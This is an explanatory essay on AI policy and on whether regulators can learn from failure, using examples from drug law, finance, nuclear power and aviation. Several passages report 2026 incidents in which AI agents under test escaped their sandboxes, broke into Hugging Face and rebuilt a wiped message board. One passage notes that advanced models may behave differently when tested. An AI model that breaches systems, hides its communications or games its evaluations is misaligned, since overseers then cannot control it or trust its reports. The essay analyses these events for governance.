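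On average, representatives were less likely to support the bills tied to the disasters. Liberals from the Northeast were the most likely to do the opposite. A bill written just after an oil spill may demand more than an ordinary one, and a legislator who rejects a strong bill might have accepted a weaker one, so this doesn't prove that disasters make legislators less willing to regulate. But it is some evidence against the idea that a disaster is enough to produce a majority for regulation.

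Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, studied an earlier stage, whether a disaster gets legislators' attention. His book *After Disaster* (1997) used news coverage and testimony to Congress to compare earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. A community of scientists and engineers came to the earthquake hearings with proposals for reducing the damage next time. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and the hearings about them dealt mostly with relief. Balleisen also credits Birkland and a co-author, Warnement, with the point that repeated crises can have more effect than a single one, because each adds to the political pressure and people have time to improve their proposals in between.

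### The drug law of 1938

The American drug law of 1938 is a standard example of a rule that followed a disaster. In 1937 a company sold a new drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous liquid. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) reports that 105 people died and that no regulation had required the company to test for toxicity before sale. The law made companies prove that a new drug was safe before selling it. Franklin Roosevelt signed it eight months after the first deaths, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*.

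Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin examined the case in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). They complain that scholars constantly repeat the claim that regulation follows tragedy but have hardly tested it. Their sources include the archived files of the FDA, the American Medical Association and the congressional committees that handled the bill.

Those committees had held their first hearings on reform in December 1933, almost four years before anyone took the elixir. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article in the FDA's magazine, reports that by 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments but Congress had stalled. The law therefore came eight months after the deaths and about four and a half years after the first hearing. When a law follows a disaster very quickly, it may have been written beforehand.

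Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010), which a former FDA employee reviewed in Asterisk, that the FDA and its allies in Congress did more than the catastrophe to bring about the law. The agency had for some time wanted the power to approve drugs. The poisonings received little press coverage at first, and most of the victims were African-American men, whom newspapers largely ignored. Public sympathy grew after an official report highlighted the death of a young white girl.

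The FDA's allies in Congress used a similar method in 1962 to rescue a failing bill that would make companies prove their drugs worked. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve thalidomide for sale in the United States. A Senate subcommittee leaked her story to The Washington Post, which published it in July, and Congress passed the bill by October. Thalidomide was largely a near miss for Americans, and it became a focusing event because the subcommittee made sure the public heard about it.

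This evidence shows that the deaths of 1937 were not enough by themselves to get the bill passed. It does not show that the bill could have passed without them, and the years of stalling suggest that the FDA would at least have waited longer. The deaths may also have changed what the law required, since MDDUS recounts that legislators redrafted the stalled bill based on the official report.

### Laws passed in a crisis

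The drug bill was ready when the disaster came, and that seems to have helped. But Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that in finance, ready-made proposals are a large part of the problem. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* sets out the pattern she calls an "Iron Law". Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong, and adopts existing proposals that often fit the problem poorly. The laws prove flawed, and the American system of checks and balances makes them hard to repair.

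Romano's main examples are the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Sarbanes-Oxley required independent audit committees and limited the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. Reformers had promoted both measures for years, although there was little research to support them, and Romano sees no sign that the measures helped financial firms survive the later crisis. Dodd-Frank required regulators to write 400 rules and carry out 87 studies, and by the law's first anniversary they had missed 104 deadlines. Romano wants such laws to include sunset clauses, which force Congress to reconsider them later, and to let regulators grant exemptions and test rules on a small scale.

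Romano's third example, the Basel accord on bank capital, weakens her case against crisis laws in particular. Expert supervisors negotiated and revised the accord over many years, yet she thinks it failed too, because markets change faster than anyone can understand them. If specialists with plenty of time also get financial rules wrong, haste may not be the main reason crisis laws disappoint. The fair comparison would be with major financial laws passed in quiet years, but by her own account there are few.

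In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argues that financial reform rarely passes without a crisis. Investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, while the financial industry is compact and well funded, so in normal times the industry wins. A crisis makes it worthwhile for an ambitious politician to organise everybody else, and reform gets through. Especially few groups push for rules to prevent a collapse of the whole financial system, because even pension funds and unions may worry that stricter rules will reduce lending and employment. A legislator who waits for calm and better information may therefore no longer have the votes. Coffee's argument is about finance, and the Acid Rain Program suggests that it does not hold in every field.

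Coffee accepts that crisis laws often have flaws, but he and Romano disagree about what happens next. Romano thinks the laws are hard to undo. She notes that Congress took decades to repeal the separation of commercial and investment banking, and eight years to exempt the smallest firms from one audit requirement in Sarbanes-Oxley. Coffee thinks the laws weaken through hesitant rule-writing, weak enforcement and later amendments, a cycle he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Dodd-Frank's rules on executive pay were already much looser by early 2012. Both can be right, because a law may go unrepealed while regulators stop enforcing it firmly.

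Romano sees the review scheduled by a sunset clause as a chance to use what people have learned since the crisis. On Coffee's account, the review would come after the public had lost interest, when the industry was strongest. A clause that requires a review but keeps the law in force unless Congress votes to change it would preserve much of the benefit Romano wants and leave the industry with less to gain by waiting.

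## Whether learning from failure is enough for AI

Romano and Coffee disagree about how well crisis laws turn out, but both assume that a country survives the crisis and can revise its rules before the next one. Some people in the debate over AI share that assumption and expect AI's failures to resemble those of bridges and banks, which did damage but which people learned from. Others fear a failure that nobody could recover from, or think that by the time people have learned from one accident, AI will have changed too much for the lessons to apply.

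### The case for trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, wrote the best-known defence of learning from failure. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasts trial and error, in which people try something new, watch for harm and correct it, with "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything without a guarantee that it will do no harm. People often cannot find out what is dangerous about a thing, or how to improve it, until they have used it, so a rule that prevents every error also prevents much of the learning that would have made the thing safer.

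Caution can also replace a known risk with an unknown one. Wildavsky argued this about very slightly toxic chemicals that people have used for a long time, according to a summary on the website Contemporary Thinkers. If a government bans one, manufacturers may switch to a substitute they know much less about.

In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote to American Scientist in April 1979, Wildavsky denied that the Three Mile Island accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He wanted societies to rely mainly on resilience, the ability to come back from a shock in better shape. He trusted anticipation less, and the essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes him describing it as "a mode of control by a central mind".

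Trial and error has drawbacks too. British railway engineers were free to experiment after the royal commission of 1849 advised against a law, and there was still no rule on wind pressure when the Tay Bridge fell thirty years later. Wildavsky himself accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance. Much of the argument is about whether AI is one of those exceptions.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric power for almost 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, until they redesigned their factories around it. They argue that people adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked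 accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet spotted the infection. If hospitals adopt such tools gradually, they can find such flaws before most patients depend on the tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act now to limit the damage from failures that nobody can predict, rather than simply wait. They call this resilience. For example, an AI model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketing department or a fraudster, so they would rely on email filters and secure browsers more than on training the model to refuse. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a flaw in one widely used model would affect every product built on it. They admit that making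 AI widely available could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if anyone ever built one.

The break-ins of 2026 count against part of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from the use of AI, not its development, and they expect time to adjust mainly because adoption is slow. But most of the break-ins happened during testing, so slow adoption could not have protected Hugging Face. On the other hand, the known harm was small, and stronger security at the target is the kind of defence they recommend.

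### Disasters that nobody survives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argues in *Existential Risks* that trial and error cannot work for every risk. He sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A recession affects one country, which recovers. An existential risk affects all of humanity, and would either kill everyone or permanently and drastically limit what humanity can become. People learned to handle epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by living through many of them. Nobody could learn from human extinction, so any defence against it has to be in place beforehand.

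Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the bomb's designers worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had to calculate whether this could happen, because they could not responsibly find out by trying it. It turned out to be physically impossible.

Bostrom's argument is sound for any disaster that would be final, but whether AI could cause one is a separate question. He imagines a superintelligent system that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a computer to do it, killing everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system that interpreted instructions this literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results. They call this a speculative risk because further research might show that its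 true probability is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. The comparison supports research more than trial and error, since the astronomers did not have to wait for an impact.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) want governments to act before the largest risks appear. They point out that societies took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and warn that for AI "decades could be too long". They would make developers of the most capable systems prove that their plans keep the risk acceptable. The proof would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which companies already use in aviation and medical devices.

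They also claim that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. That depends on the kind of preparation. Hiring inspectors who turn out to have little to do wastes some salaries, but blocking a useful technology can lead to deaths. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) mentions the argument that heavy regulation of nuclear power led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths because countries burned dirtier fuels instead.

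### What learning from failure requires

The histories of bridges, banks and weapons suggest that learning from failure works when four conditions hold:

- The harm is small enough to recover from.
- Investigators can find out what caused it.
- Similar cases recur, so a lesson from one applies to the next.
- There is time to change the rules before a worse failure.

AI failures have so far met the condition on harm. Whether they continue to meet it depends partly on who is in danger. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has pointed out that the damage from a technology is limited when it mainly endangers its users. If flying were too dangerous to be worth it, people would stop flying. This limit is missing when the danger falls on others. A laboratory can go on studying a virus that might escape and infect millions of people who had no say in the research. Similarly, customers will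 abandon an AI assistant that keeps deleting their files, but they have less reason to give up one that occasionally breaks into a stranger's computer.

Competition can weaken the incentive to be cautious with a dangerous technology, even when its users are at risk. The US Air Force kept flying nuclear-armed bombers after several crashes because it feared a surprise attack more than another crash. Garfinkel is fairly optimistic about accidents because engineers can usually make a technology safer over time. His exception is an early accident so severe that people can no longer fix anything, which is the case Bostrom worries about.

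The causes of AI failures can sometimes be traced. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack describes how its agents combined several security flaws to escape their test environment. Slower harms are much harder to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people can usually tell when a vehicle has failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. By contrast, they note that researchers still disagree about what social media has done to its users. They expect some uses of AI to be like transport and others to be like social media. Trial and error is likely to work much better for the uses that are like transport.

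An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes. There is no such record for an AI catastrophe, and experts' estimates of its probability differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on those estimates. But the lack of a record also weakens the case for trial and error, because recovering from the failures of past technologies is little evidence about a kind of failure that has never happened. Smaller failures do recur. Anthropic disclosed a fault in a test environment, and the same fault was behind Meta's break-in, so developers can learn from each other's mistakes if they publish them.

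### Ten doublings in forty months

Bridges hardly changed in the 40 months between the Silver Bridge collapse and the inspection standards, so the standards still suited them.

AI models change much faster. The safety evaluator METR measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes on half of its attempts. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate there would be 40/4, or 10, doublings in 40 months, and the horizon would grow by a factor of

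2¹⁰ = 1,024

Suppose the best model can complete a one-hour task on the day of an accident. By the time a rule arrives 40 months later, the best model could complete a 1,024-hour task, about six months of full-time work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If it is seven months, roughly METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, the factor is only about 52. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the recent pace is continuing.

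The time horizon also does not measure danger. A model that can do tasks a thousand times longer is not necessarily a thousand times more harmful, and one that fails half the time is not ready for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that such tests measure progress in AI methods, while most people and organisations take much longer to change how they work.

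The calculation also does not show that every rule would be out of date. A list of approved safety tests might be useless after ten doublings, but a duty to report break-ins would still make sense. Governments can also move faster than they did after the Silver Bridge collapse.

Mengesha goes further, arguing that companies and governments must work out how to coordinate before the first serious AI failure. The institutions that coordinate responses to nuclear accidents and epidemics built up trust over decades of practice, but AI failures may be more severe and leave less time to respond. He proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. Officials could then find gaps between the plans before an accident happens.

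### How organisations miss their own warnings

Even with enough time, an organisation has to notice its small failures and act on them. Charles Perrow, whose theory Sagan tested on the American nuclear force, doubted that this would always be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he identified two features that together make a system dangerous. One is complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they come from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

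At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the instruments gave the operators confusing information about the reactor. The operators had trained for the faults they expected, but not for this combination. Perrow thought that neither experience nor foresight could make nuclear power safe enough, and that society should therefore abandon it.

Groups of AI agents share some of these features. They can combine flaws that no tester considered, and they act faster than a person can review. But a developer can stop a program and restore an earlier copy, which loosens the coupling considerably. This helps less once the agents have reached someone else's computers.

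The more optimistic theory that Sagan tested drew on work by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley, who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing if the deck is not clear. Crews practise constantly, report their own mistakes, and let whoever knows most about a problem take charge of it. La Porte and his colleagues called organisations that work this way "high-reliability organisations". Disasters would do too much harm to be an acceptable way for them to learn, so they learn from drills and minor errors.

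It is not clear that AI companies could copy them. A carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times, with equipment that changes slowly and no competitors racing to do it first. The near misses Sagan describes also show that strict discipline does not guarantee that an organisation will learn.

In her 1996 study of the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how warnings can lose their force. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers had found them eroded after earlier flights. Each time, the shuttle had returned safely, and the erosion gradually came to seem acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters objected to launching in the cold. By then they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show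 that it was safe. In Vaughan's account, the managers who overruled them sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe to fly.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same conditions exist at AI companies. Competition makes safety tests look like delays. Each release that causes no disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter tests on the next model, even if that model is more capable. Safety researchers' findings may not reach the people who decide on a release. The companies also write and run many of their own tests, which the paper compares to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing employees did much of that safety certification on behalf of the American aviation regulator before two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

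Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that, because they chose cases that ended in disaster, they cannot show how often such drift leads to one. They also concede that the evidence about AI companies is equally consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking whether a company revises its safety policy in response to new safety findings, which would indicate learning, or in response to its competitors, which would indicate drift.

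By that test, Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause looks more like drift, because the new policy depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is. OpenAI's pauses after its agents escaped look more like learning. A few decisions by two companies are too little evidence to settle the matter.

### A race that a warning shot does not slow

Developers could also learn that AI is more dangerous than they had thought and still not slow down. The game model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives one explanation. Two developers are close to building human-level AI, and one of them, the leader, deploys it first. The leader's expected payoff L and the follower's expected payoff F are

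L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of a safe system, π is the probability that the system is safe, D is the harm that each developer suffers if it is not, I is the cost of deploying, and S is the follower's share of the prize. Subtracting one payoff from the other gives the advantage of going first:

L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I

The result does not depend on the harm D. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system has a 60 percent chance of being safe and the follower gets nothing. A warning shot then convinces both developers that a disaster would do each of them 500 in harm, not 50.

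| Harm to each developer | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | −20 | 50 |
| 500 | −150 | −200 | 50 |

After the warning shot, both developers expect a heavy loss whatever they do, but each still does better by going first.

This result depends on the rival deploying anyway when a developer waits, with the same chance of disaster. A developer that waits therefore loses the prize and is no safer. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is much better than losing 150. The paper contrasts its result with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, both can hold back if the expected loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

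The result also holds only if the winner takes almost the whole prize. If the two developers shared it equally, S would be 0.5 and the leader would end up 10 worse off than the follower, so neither would hurry. This is why the paper recommends sharing the profits from AI as well as making the leader liable for deploying an unsafe system.

A real warning shot might change more than D. It could also lower π by convincing developers that their safety methods often fail. In the example, if the chance of a safe system fell to 5 percent, going first would be worth 5 less than following, and a developer would prefer to wait. The drop would have to be roughly that large, because at 30 percent going first is still worth 20 more.

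Distrust of a rival has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer believes that its own system has a 70 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent. If its loss from a disaster rises from 50 to 500, its advantage from going first rises from 70 to 160. A warning shot therefore gives a company a reason to hurry if it thinks it is more careful than its competitors.

The response to the 2026 break-ins does not fit the model well, since OpenAI delayed a product and Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. But the pauses were short, and the model describes the last stage of a race for a decisive prize. The companies may not have thought they had reached that stage.

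### Acting before the evidence is complete

Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and so do Bengio and his co-authors. The two groups disagree about restrictions. Bengio and his co-authors want governments to be ready to require licences to develop the most capable models, while Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not limit people's freedom because of a danger that some reasonable people do not believe in.

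The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Rules based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

One way around the dilemma is to agree now on a rule that takes effect only when AI reaches a certain capability. Bengio and colleagues propose rules that tighten automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if progress slows. For instance, a law might require much stronger security for any model that can break into well-defended networks without help. Someone who doubts that such models are coming should find this law easier to accept than an immediate restriction, because it would impose little burden if they never arrived.

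Such a rule depends on good measurement. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, since the model may do better with extra tools or in a slightly different setting. Bengio and his co-authors also warn that advanced systems may behave differently during tests, so they recommend large safety margins.

Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avert a disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. Companies can also rewrite thresholds they set for themselves, so such voluntary commitments are at best a stopgap until governments set binding thresholds.

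Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", which means putting off most restrictions but spending heavily now on the ability to impose them later. Governments would hire experts, set up secure testing, gather information from developers and give regulators flexible legal powers. This takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. Winter and Bullock distrust detailed early rules because officials are bad at predicting technology. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

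The plan allows almost unlimited spending. Under it, a measure is worth its cost even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money is wasted. Such spending is justified only if AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and within about ten years. Someone who thinks that unlikely could still support the plan with an ordinary budget.

Deciding when to use the new powers is a harder problem. The OCC had ample authority over JPMorgan in 2012 but did not question the model change that lowered the bank's measured risk. A capability trigger would at least make it harder for a regulator to do nothing, but legislators would have to agree on the threshold in advance. Winter and Bullock's plan lets them postpone that agreement.

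## Institutions proposed for AI on the model of older ones

Whether governments restrict AI now or prepare to do so later, someone has to find out what the companies are doing and have a way to stop them. Most proposals for how to do this copy an institution from an older industry.

### An accident investigator

The NTSB, which can recommend changes but not order them, investigates air crashes as well as bridge collapses. It uses data from flight recorders, which the law requires airliners to carry. Pilots can also report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually waives the penalty for an unintentional mistake if the pilot reports it promptly.

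In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a similar board for AI and cybersecurity. The board's five members could subpoena evidence and would have to publish their findings, but could not regulate, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The board would also examine failures of government oversight and collect anonymous reports of near misses. AI companies now do most of the investigating when their own agents break into systems, and critics see this as a conflict of interest, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. In November lawmakers from both parties backed a bill for a cyber and AI review board, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

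The board's recommendations can go unheeded for years in aviation, as with bridges. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Since 2008 the board had been recommending equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). After the crash the Senate unanimously passed a bill to require it. The House fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed to pass that bill quickly, and later passed a different one. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* that the two houses still had not agreed on a bill in late July 2026.

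Defenders of the model can reply that an investigator without other powers is more credible. The NTSB blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly so close to the airport and for not acting on its own data, and would have had to blame itself if it had written the flight rules.

A board investigating AI incidents could not reconstruct what an agent did unless the company had kept good logs, and the federal guidance to keep them is voluntary. Anonymous reporting would also protect an AI company less than it protects a pilot, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Readers could often guess which company had the near miss.

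### Reviewers inside the company

Banks employ people to check their models, and American supervisors expect these reviewers to provide "effective challenge". Two AI companies promised something similar in September 2026. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent employee-level access. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

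The two arrangements have opposite weaknesses. A bank's reviewer works for the bank, so her independence is always in some doubt. But the bank can give her authority to reject a model, and a government supervisor can ask why she approved it. An embedded evaluator works for another organisation and may see as much as she does, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that at most AI companies an outsider can only ask, warn or publish. In the Los Angeles Times, David Victor, a professor at the University of California San Diego, doubts that embedded evaluators would even be independent enough.

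OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The company wiped a message board that the agents had been using, but the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. Someone with the authority to halt the evaluations could have kept them off until the engineers understood the problem.

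Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to name the person who can stop a system and to show that this person has used or tested that power. They want someone whose pay does not depend on the outcome to challenge each important decision in writing before it is made. They also want the company to publish how many decisions it changed after a challenge.

A manager who is personally accountable for any disaster might refuse every risk, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. One proposed solution is to judge the manager on whether he disclosed the evidence and replied to warnings, not on how things turned out. This does not solve the problem at JPMorgan, where reviewers saw the weakness in a risk model and approved it anyway.

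They also looked at fifty older mechanisms, including banking supervision, and found that almost every one began when one party adopted one rule without waiting for the rest. This supports starting with voluntary steps, but the list includes only mechanisms that grew, so it leaves out the voluntary rules that companies adopted and then forgot.

### Outside audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts check an AI company's safety claims, much as accountants check its finances. The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its products, because a model can do harm before release. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much to rely on an audit's result. The proposal's costs and dates are rough estimates from January 2026.

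| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, with limited internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Main systems, samples of logs, staff interviews | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
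| AAL-3 | Years | All models, data and decisions | Very sophisticated deception, tampered chips | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with surprise inspections and tests of hardware | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI would probably have missed the agents that probed Hugging Face in May 2026, because it covers a single system and relies mostly on the company's own statements for the rest. At AAL-2, auditors read samples of the testing logs and ask about earlier incidents, so they might have found the agents.

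The case for checking companies' claims rests partly on what other industries hid. After vetoing Senate Bill 1047, California's governor asked a group of scholars for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, drew lessons from three industries:

- **Tobacco.** Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single mild sentence on the packet.
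- **Energy.** Oil companies' internal simulations predicted serious harm from climate change. Independent assessment could have given governments the same evidence sooner.
- **The internet.** Its designers built it for a small group of users who trusted each other. In 1988 a student released a program to count the connected machines, and it disrupted 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Many of the weaknesses remained as businesses and the public came online.

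Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should "trust but verify". They recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators. They also recommend a system for reporting harm, since existing regulators could act on many of the reports without new powers. They cite pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that supported innovation and public trust.

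They chose cases in which regulation could have changed the outcome, so the cases show the harm secrecy can do but not how often companies hide a danger. They also say they are not accusing AI companies of having the tobacco industry's motives. California's SB 53, which the governor signed three months later, does not require developers to hire auditors.

A well-known flaw in financial auditing is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and they want it created without waiting for a scandal. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Some of the group work for organisations that test or insure AI and might gain from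 the plan, which is a reason to have a body that inspects the auditors.

Audits may also go out of date quickly, since a company can change its model while the auditors are still writing. The paper proposes that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. By late 2026, evaluators had tried audits at about the first level, and the companies that signed the White House accord had promised more.

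### Peer review among competitors

On 28 March 1979 a fairly minor cooling fault at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown. Nobody was injured, but the clean-up took 14 years and cost more than $1 billion, according to Marsh's *5 lessons from the three mile island nuclear accident*. The accident also hurt the owners of every other plant, because public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, as Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters, notes in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*.

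In December 1979, the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in response to recommendations from the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident. INPO's teams include operators from similar plants, who travel from site to site to examine each other's work, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *40 Years After Three Mile Island, Nuclear Plants Are Among the Safest*. INPO grades each plant but has no legal power to punish one that gets a bad grade.

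In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why companies complied anyway. INPO announced the grades at a yearly meeting of chief executives, where a poor grade was embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer required companies to belong to INPO and considered their grades when it set premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, reinforced both pressures.

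Peer pressure from INPO had little effect on the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania until the government closed the plant. INPO had criticised the management for years before the NRC shut the plant in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment of the management, and the chief executive left soon afterwards.

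Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, wants an equivalent for AI. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind instead proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. It would test the most powerful models before release, and the industry would fund it, according to Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*. FINRA would be a stricter model than INPO because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and a federal agency approves its rules. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

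The conditions that helped INPO are mostly missing in AI. American utilities in 1979 generally had their own territories, so they didn't lose customers by telling each other about a faulty valve. AI companies compete directly, and Victor expects few of them to lend their best engineers or risk leaking their methods. He proposes paying engineers to work for the new body instead. He also worries that the government can no longer credibly threaten to step in.

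Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but membership is voluntary and several start-ups are reluctant to join, as Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. A voluntary AI body would face the same problem whenever a new developer caught up with the companies that founded it.

Making companies share the cost of a disaster could replace some of the missing pressure. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited nuclear companies' liability and had the government cover part of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the government later withdrew its cover and spread more of the risk across the industry. A company that must help pay for a competitor's accident has a reason to care how the competitor operates. But the scheme charges nearly flat rates, so an operator saves little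 by being careful.

Khan, the former FTC chair, objects to self-regulation. She thinks the bodies Meta set up from about 2018 to oversee its own conduct served mainly to hold off government scrutiny. Jury trials later revealed that the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. She wants mandatory testing and independent supervision. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, accuses the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

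*Beyond Training* (2026) supports part of Khan's case. It compares four settings for governing AI and rates self-regulation the weakest, because some verification methods need a trusted outsider to certify the results. Its definition of self-regulation excludes industry bodies with accredited laboratories or independent auditors, so a well-designed industry body might do better. Bhardwaj accepts the dangers that Khan and Gomez describe but replies that private oversight works only with public authority behind it. His reply is consistent with what happened at Peach Bottom, but it also means that an AI version of INPO cannot make up for the lack of a regulator. Khan's alternative has a practical difficulty too, which is that Congress, in her view, now struggles to pass even popular measures.

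### Proof of safety before operation

American law has required a licence for civilian reactors since 1954, before the country had a commercial nuclear power plant. The burden of proof is on the applicant, who must show that the plant is safe enough.

Nobody can run a reactor for 100,000 years to count the meltdowns, so engineers estimate the risk from its parts. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in ten years, and each of two backup pumps fails one time in a hundred. The chance of losing all cooling in a given year is

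0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 years. The calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently and that the operators do not make things worse. At Three Mile Island, which had a licence, misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling.

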